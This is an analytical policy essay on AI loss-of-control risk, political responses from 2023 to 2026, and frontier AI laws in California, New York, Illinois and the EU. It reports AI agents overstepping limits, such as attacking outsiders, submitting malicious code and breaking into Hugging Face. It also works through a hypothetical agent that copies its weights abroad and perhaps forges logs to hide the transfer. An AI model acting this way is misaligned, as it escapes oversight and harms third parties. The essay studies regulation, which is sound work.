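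Remedies for present harms and for existential risk sometimes compete. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased and abusive material from training data might be a priority for reducing present harms but ineffective against existential risk. Detailed logs of AI agents' actions can help a developer trace an agent that has escaped, but they may also preserve private conversations. A regulator with ten engineers has to choose between testing a frontier model for deception and auditing a bank's loan software.

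Better evidence on the size of the risks would make that last choice easier, but two officials who agreed on every probability could still assign the engineers differently if their values differed. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the camps do differ in their values. People who focus on existential risk tend to want to protect the greatest number, including future generations, while critics who focus on present harms tend to give priority to people who are already badly off.

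### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Some critics suspect that the distraction is deliberate, or at least convenient. Bristow and colleagues list several ways companies may benefit. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. Executives who warn about it get to advise regulators. Heavy safety rules may burden small competitors more than large companies, and a debate about extinction leaves less time for copyright, surveillance or low pay. News organisations also benefit, because stories about doom attract readers. Academics who warn about extinction can therefore help companies without intending to.

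The best-known example is the suggestion by Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2023 that the American government should license companies it trusts to train AI responsibly. Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival Stability AI, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat", according to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*. The worry is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the companies they cover. OpenAI could easily afford the lawyers and safety tests that a licence might require, but a start-up might not be able to.

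Many AI companies have fought rules based on extinction risk, which they should welcome if talk of extinction mainly brought them favourable rules. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that industry advocates tried to stop SB 1047, and that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The article is an opinion piece and openly hostile to the industry, but it shows how much a large company was prepared to spend against regulation.

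This doesn't refute the suspicion about OpenAI, because AI companies have different interests. Meta was publishing its models for anyone to use, so a licensing system would have threatened its strategy in a way it didn't threaten OpenAI's. A company may also welcome general talk of danger but oppose any law that carries fines. The promises AI companies made at the White House in 2023, which Hanna and Bender call "toothless", fit this pattern. The support some company heads gave to a slowdown in September 2026 fits it less well, unless they expected nobody to act on it. The most defensible version of the critics' claim is therefore that companies can gain from talk of extinction as long as it doesn't lead to strict, binding rules.

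The industry's most effective argument in Washington may have been about China rather than extinction. Responsible Statecraft reports that, by the investor Marc Andreessen's account, the policymakers he spoke to favoured regulation until he brought up China. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said his party would support no meaningful AI regulation, to preserve America's technological lead. Right or wrong, this argument works against rules on present harms as well as rules on extinction, since a law on biased hiring software would also cost American companies money. If Congress has neglected people like Williams, warnings about China may have had more to do with it than warnings about extinction.

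Companies have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, while he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out current problems. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has called debates about extinction a distraction from the conversations people should have. Both may well have been sincere. But a company that builds powerful models benefits if legislators regard the dangers of those models as science fiction, so suspicion about motives can apply to people who dismiss extinction risk as well as to those who warn of it.

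Campaigners for AI safety have wealthy backers of their own. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left on bad terms, signed the pause letter. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, said the letter promoted a view of AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

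Müller and Spielkamp describe more direct influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich, who was one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The placement shows that the funder had access to an important office, but not that Katz changed what Heinrich did. Any objection to such arrangements should also apply to the industry's lobbyists and to foundations that fund work on present harms.

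None of this shows whether AI could escape human control. Price and Connelly warn that people with something to lose often attack the motives of those who bring bad news, and they advise decision-makers to ignore such attacks unless they bear on the messenger's credibility. Their advice is sound, even though they have an interest in the matter, as Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Connelly was its director.

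A speaker's motive affects credibility when listeners have only the speaker's word. If Altman said that OpenAI's next model was dangerously powerful, and nobody else could examine it, his interest in appearing to have such a model would be a good reason to doubt him. That interest would not be a reason to doubt AISI's account of what Mythos 5 did in July 2026, which came from a government body's own records. Likewise, Williams spent 30 hours in jail regardless of what Meta may gain when people talk about present harms instead of future ones.

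## Why did governments take up the subject, drop it and return to it?

The argument that people might lose control of AI changed little between 2023 and 2026, but governments' interest in it rose, fell and rose again. New evidence about AI explains part of this. Elections, money and rivalry with China probably explain at least as much.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or accidental. Britain set up the institute that became AISI, and the United States announced its own.

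The timing was largely due to ChatGPT, then a year old, and to the Statement on AI Risk, which had made it respectable for ministers to discuss extinction. The declaration also committed its signatories to very little. It put no limits on what anyone could build, so a government that signed it in 2023 could ignore it in 2025 without breaking any promise.

By the Paris summit in February 2025, the organisers had replaced "Safety" in the title with "Action". President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote about €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, though Britain complained that it contained too little about national security. That month Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

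Since Bletchley, the disasters that people had warned about had not happened, and companies were spending enormous sums that every government wanted to attract. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost, which made any rule that slowed American developers look riskier. Donald Trump had also returned to office, and he soon revoked a Biden directive on AI oversight and told his agencies to plan for American dominance, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The resulting plan of July 2025 contained 103 recommendations and described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance", according to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). That autumn Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, dismissed existential risk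 from AI, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

The subject didn't disappear everywhere. The European Union kept implementing its 2024 AI Act. In the summer of 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a measure that would have overridden state AI laws, and a second attempt to override them failed that December, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Most of those senators were presumably not thinking about extinction, but they would not stop states from regulating AI without federal rules to replace state laws.

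### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software extraordinarily quickly, and withheld it from the public because of the danger. Trump's officials had spent months dismissing the national-security risks of AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in what they said and did after the announcement. By early May the White House was preparing to vet the most powerful new models, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

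The change was uneven. Later in May Trump postponed an order on AI, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sacks had just spoken with him, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, though it is unclear how much they influenced the decision. In June he signed an order that let companies choose whether to submit new models for review. Yet the same month his government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks, fearing that users could get around their safeguards. Garekar notes that the government had to rely on export-control law because no AI safety law existed.

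All of this was about cybersecurity. An official could worry that criminals would use Mythos to rob banks without believing that Mythos might act on its own. In the July incidents, AI agents attacked outsiders nobody had told them to attack. That made it harder to separate worries about misuse from worries about loss of control, since both could now lead to similar attacks.

### September 2026

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the probability of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Other prominent researchers, including Paul Christiano, backed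 the warning that month.

The report of what colleagues believed added little to the evidence about AI from the July incidents, but its political effect was much greater. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said that Washington needed to "wake up". Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, went on the talk show The View and pointed to legislation on AI's catastrophic risks. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked the Speaker of the House for a special session. Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns.

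Two days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a long essay. He wrote that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He argued that no company could do this alone, so democratic governments should coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

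Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." On 14 September he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during Huang's talk at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the alarm was a hoax and that robots would not take over the world. On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He meant that their call was suspicious, but it could equally be a sign that they were frightened.

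Sacks replied more carefully. He suspected regulatory capture, and said that a company alarmed by its own unreleased models could slow down without permission. That is true, but it doesn't address Amodei's point that other companies would carry on. Sacks also suggested that Anthropic feared being sued over a severe cyberattack. It may have, but a company has little to fear from such lawsuits unless it thinks such an attack is fairly likely, so Sacks concedes part of Amodei's warning by suggesting this motive.

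In Congress, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill. But on 16 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Everett and Gold (2026) concluded in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections had essentially gone.

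Trump's position was becoming unusual internationally. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The US and Chinese governments have since discussed common guardrails. In November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international compact on human control of AI.

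### A new name and a task force

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The change confuses a debate that already had few clear terms. In the new official vocabulary, a bank's fraud filter could count as "super intelligence", which is almost the same word campaigners were using for something they wanted nobody to build.

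Heads of AI companies also signed a safety accord with Trump that month that he called "morally binding". In early October he named four people to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, alongside Andrew Ferguson, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members include Vance, who had dismissed safety concerns in Paris, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

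Its members first had to settle a dispute inside the administration. Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. The Commerce Department had by then carried out these reviews on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sacks and Michael feared that new rules would slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes these camps and quotes Kupor, who insisted that everyone agreed on the need to win.

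Kupor's main objection to legislation was that fixed rules would soon be out of date. He has a point, since thresholds based on training compute have aged badly. But Congress can also give an agency the power to update rules, as it has done for medicines and aircraft. Kupor and other officials put more faith in outside audits and direct reports to company boards, because a company that misled its investors about them could face severe penalties under securities law. That might deter a company from hiding a dangerous model, but it wouldn't stop one that disclosed the danger and went ahead.

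The task force first met on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", the last of which comes closest to loss of control. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, and Michael was to build a system for reporting them. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. No statute backs the warning, so it depends on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president and on powers from other laws, such as the export controls he had used in June. By early December the task force had announced no results.

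### Congress after the midterms

The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and AI immediately became an issue in their contest for Senate leader. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged the incumbent, Chuck Schumer, and promised mandatory safeguards and liability for AI companies. "The Senate moves like a glacier," he said (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He also proposed compulsory independent evaluation of leading developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

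Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates on 19 November asking for a plan they could begin on their first day. The letter suggests a select committee on AI and asks the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, which I. J. Good had imagined in 1965 (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). It also raises energy bills, water for farmers and the disappearance of entry-level jobs.

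Schumer had led an earlier attempt in 2023, when he organised nine closed meetings on AI for senators, with technology executives prominent among the guests. The meetings led to a report that mainly recommended new funding, and the bills of that period stalled. Schumer blamed the Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the secrecy as well, because the press and the public could not follow the proposals or see why anyone should act. They had asked Schumer for open hearings at the time, so they are not neutral, but their complaint is reasonable.

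By early December Congress had passed no law on loss of control, although the incoming Democratic majority was arguing for action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats from January. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and 67 to override a veto, so any law will need Republican votes, which some Republicans are willing to provide. In June Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some Democrats wanted a compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping rules.

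### Left and right on both sides

The signatories of the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; an adviser to the Pope; five Nobel laureates; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters, also signed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bernie Sanders, who is far to the left and agrees with Bannon on little else, has put forward a bill aimed at superintelligence. Both distrust very rich men who make decisions for everyone.

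The people who reject the alarm are just as politically mixed. Trump, Sacks and Huang want American companies to move faster. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), writing in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, accuse Democrats of hysteria in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. They suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. Sacks, from the right, also attributed the call for a slowdown to commercial motives.

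Both groups of critics prefer to rely on existing law. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. It argues that AI is a tool with many uses, so regulators in medicine, communications and defence should each deal with it in their own field. Lind also notes that Trump agrees with Lina Khan, who attacked large technology companies as Joe Biden's competition regulator. On 19 September Trump wrote that the criminal and civil justice system could deal with any bad uses of AI. Khan wrote that there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books".

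This works well for a hospital's diagnostic software, which already has a regulator, but badly for an unreleased model, which belongs to no sector until something goes wrong. Lind also makes Khan sound more satisfied with existing law than she was. In the post he quotes, she wanted to pursue "any new efforts" alongside enforcement, and those efforts could include the duties that Trump rejects.

A politician's party is a poor guide to their position on this issue. It matters more whether they believe what AI companies say about their products, and whether they fear a powerful company more than a powerful regulator. A cross-party coalition can win a vote, as the 99 to 1 defeat of preemption showed. It is harder to hold together when its members have to agree on what a law should require, because Bannon and Sanders would want very different people to enforce it.

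### What do the polls measure?

Americans have become more uneasy about AI, but the questions behind the usual figures measure different things.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Released with the superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never; a further 34% only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe |
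| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited; 9% more excited than concerned |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Importance of "AI and data centers" to the vote for Congress | 56% a crucial or major factor |

The 2025 poll is the only one of the three about superhuman AI. Its first two answers combined show that 64 per cent wanted at least proof of safety first, which is close to what the statement demands. A majority also called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to develop such AI, and almost three-quarters wanted strong regulation. These are large numbers, but the campaigners released them to support their own demand, and Transformer discloses that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. It is also easy to agree that something should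 be safe before anyone builds it, and the reported answers don't show how many people would still agree if waiting meant slower medical research or a Chinese lead.

Pew's results are better evidence of a trend, because Pew has asked the question for years. In 2021, 37 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited. Among people aged 18 to 34, the figure rose from 40 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. But people concerned about AI in daily life may be worried about jobs, privacy, children or fraud, and someone who had never heard of loss of control could give the same answer as Hubinger.

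Neither poll measures how highly voters rank the issue. The exit poll comes closer, and Hickok and Rotenberg cite it as a reason for every senator to pay attention. However, its question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose because of electricity bills, water and noise. In the same poll, 76 per cent of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the economy. The question also let voters call AI a major factor and say the same of prices, immigration and health care. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

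In late September, when warnings of extinction were all over the news, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on household electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Members may have thought electricity costs would decide votes, or this may only have been the issue on which they could agree.

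## Which rules short of a ban address loss of control?

Congress has not acted, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules that name loss of control as a danger. The rules apply to developers of the most capable models and mostly require them to explain in writing how they manage the danger, do what they have written, and report certain incidents. None of the three American laws stops a company from building or releasing a model that could escape its control.

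### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Under the bill, a developer had to be able to shut such a model down promptly and completely before starting to train it. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it in-house for much beyond training and testing. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

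Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the first priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto, put those recommendations into law. The newsletter calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

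SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its bar on releasing dangerous models, its general duty of care and its yearly audit. It also dropped a rule that data centres must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model. The new law lowered the penalties as well. Under SB 1047, the state could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's training compute for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat. If that compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

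Newsom's stated objection explains little of this, because SB 53 still covers only models above 10^26 operations and so also leaves out smaller models. SB 53 demands less of the companies it covers, and the industry had fought hard against the earlier bill's demands. There was a respectable argument for starting small, though. Nobody had established what "reasonable care" means for a frontier model, so developers would have learned the answer from a court after something went wrong. Disclosure can give legislators the evidence they need to write a more precise standard later. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

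New York took a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to change it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's and cut the fines by 90%, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law restores the yearly outside audit, which the other two laws do not require (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

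### What do the laws require?

The table draws on the texts of the three state laws (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) and on the EU's AI Act and its code of practice.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
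|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Any provider of such a model on the EU market |
| Risk covered | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident | Same | Same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
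| Names loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the code |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

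The state laws count an incident as catastrophic only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The laws have no separate category for permanent harm, so human extinction would fall in the same category as an escaped model destroying a billion dollars' worth of servers. They also leave out accumulative risks and the gradual erosion of human power, because the damage has to come from a single incident.

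None of the three laws defines loss of control, a term with no agreed meaning. If an agent ignores an instruction to stop, then obeys it ten minutes later, its developer may reasonably wonder whether it has evaded control. The European code does have a test, but it is loose.

In all three states, the central duty is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risk that a model used in-house will get around its oversight. But the company decides what to promise, so skipping a test for self-copying breaks the law only if the company's framework promised that test. Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a minimal framework in general terms. Journalists and customers can at least see how little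 it promises. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report them.

The Illinois audit is meant to ensure that developers follow their frameworks. From 2028, an outside firm with access to unredacted documents must examine each large developer every year. The firm can have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It will check whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether its models are safe. Bullock praises the design but expects it to weaken over time, because developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and auditors will compete to cause them the least trouble. Illinois also gave no agency explicit power to set standards for the audits.

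The EU goes further by requiring developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk under its AI Act. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission named loss of control over a model as one of the systemic risks in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Signatories to the code must always assess this risk and three others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

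The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to divide each of these risks into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and to decide in advance how they will judge whether the risk is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for errors, including anything their tests may have missed. They may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. Of the four sets of rules, this requirement comes closest to a duty to stop.

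The developer still makes the judgement itself. But before release it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold and at least five random samples from each relevant test. It must also give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed. How well the AI Office can use all this depends on its staff. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting endorsed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They noted that Britain's AISI had recruited leading specialists even though it has no regulation to enforce.

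### An escape that harms nobody

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses it in-house to write software. An agent running on the model copies the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to a rented server abroad and runs the copy there. It attacks nobody. Nine days later an engineer notices the server bill, and the company shuts the copy down and deletes it. The table treats every law as fully in force. For comparison, it also includes two proposals, SB 1047 and the draft federal Great American AI Act.

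| Rules | Must the company report the escape? | Could it face a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the model deceived the company in a sufficiently dangerous way | Only for a related breach, such as breaking its own framework |
| New York | Same, unless the regulator adds a wider duty | Same |
| Illinois | Same | Same, and an auditor might find the breach |
| EU | Yes, if it signed the code | Yes, if it had failed to manage the risk |
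| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if the escape demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Yes, if it had not taken reasonable care |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Probably | Yes, for breaching its duties under the act |

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control and theft or unauthorised copying of the weights, count only if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, but there was no harm here, so only the fourth, deception, could apply. The company must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

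Whether the company must report the escape therefore depends on how the agent got out. If the company's network allowed the agent to copy files to any address and it did so, the company has nothing to report. If the agent forged log entries to hide the transfer, the company may have to report it, but only if the forgery shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The company makes that assessment first, and it has strong reason to conclude that a copy that sat idle on a server for nine days showed no such increase in risk.

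The escape is not an offence in itself either. Whether the state can penalise the company, or even learns of the escape, depends on the company's earlier promises, its openness or an employee's willingness to report. If the company's framework promised that weights would never leave its own machines without approval, it may have broken that promise, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it then published a misleading account of how well it manages catastrophic risk, it would commit another violation. The escape might also appear in the summaries of risks from in-house use that the company sends to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months. An engineer whose job includes assessing such risks could report it to the attorney general without fear of dismissal if she had reasonable cause to think it revealed a specific and substantial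 danger.

New York's law has the same four categories, but its regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to make harmless escapes reportable without new legislation. The original New York bill would have covered them, since it treated any event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm as a safety incident. SB 1047 explicitly listed the "escape" of a model's weights.

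The real incidents of 2026 are also hard to fit into the four categories in the state definitions. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project in July, nobody was killed or injured, and the model deceived the project's maintainer rather than its own developer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without hurting anyone. This supports LawAI's warning that the state laws may suit such incidents poorly.

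The European code handles the example better. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. The AI Act is less clear, because it defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that had not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, could argue that no such result had occurred. It could also point out that the model was unreleased and that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Signatories have accepted duties during development too, so the code is stricter here than the Act it is meant to explain.

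Under the state laws, officials may hear nothing about a loss of control until it has injured someone. One argument for requiring injury is that AI agents do unexpected things every day, and an office that received thousands of reports of trivial faults might overlook a serious one. But legislators could exclude trivial faults by listing the reportable events, such as a model copying its weights to an outside machine or disabling its own monitoring. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because a near miss reveals the same fault in the system as a collision.

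### Which models do the thresholds catch?

All of this assumes that the escaped model counts as a frontier model. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated this figure. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

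The state laws count the total computing power used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. If a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws apply, although neither stage would reach the threshold alone. Some of the models Kaplan had in mind might therefore be covered after all if his figures leave out any of these stages. The EU also counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, which the state laws do not mention. This could matter a great deal when a company uses a large model to generate training data for a smaller one.

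If Kaplan's figures match the legal count, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside the three state laws. The company is still covered if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But it must publish risk assessments and report incidents only for its frontier models, and California and Illinois encourage reports about others without requiring them. If the agent in the example had run on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, these laws would not have required the company to report the escape, even if people had died.

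California's whistleblower rules are an exception, because they protect employees who report a catastrophic risk from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, whatever its size. They could therefore protect an engineer who warned the attorney general about a model that her employer has no duty to mention.

The European threshold is ten times lower, so it easily covers a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but it risks covering too many models. The experts who drafted the code assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Many of these would be far from the frontier. The Act lets a developer argue that a particular model lacks the most advanced capabilities, and the experts wanted a quick and reliable procedure for this.

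Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold miss dangerous models, while cheaper computing power lets more companies cross it with ordinary ones. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2027. As Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, and a narrow one misses risky models.

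The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the state's definition. But the department can only recommend a change, and legislators would have to pass an amendment. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027, although its $100 million cost test would have remained. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency can change a definition faster, but a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court.

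Updating the compute threshold would help only until the next improvement in algorithms. A more durable rule would use compute to identify the companies at the frontier, then apply the duty to report incidents to all their general-purpose models, as California already does with its whistleblower protections. This rule would still miss a small company that made a very capable model with little compute. Covering that company would require capability tests, which are less reliable if models can recognise them.

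### What has the federal government done?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, the law firm Alston & Bird reports. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. It did not deter Illinois or New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot by itself preempt, or override, state laws. That would require a federal statute, which Congress has so far refused to pass.

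The National Security Agency oversees the voluntary pre-release reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026, which evaluate how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The reviews could reveal some abilities that an escaping model would use, but their purpose is not to address loss of control. An export-control order that month barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock objects that the company got no proper hearing. The federal government therefore had few options between requesting a voluntary review and forcing a model's withdrawal.

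The Great American AI Act would fill that gap. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It borrows most of its rules on frontier models from the state laws, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows, but with several changes that bear on loss of control:

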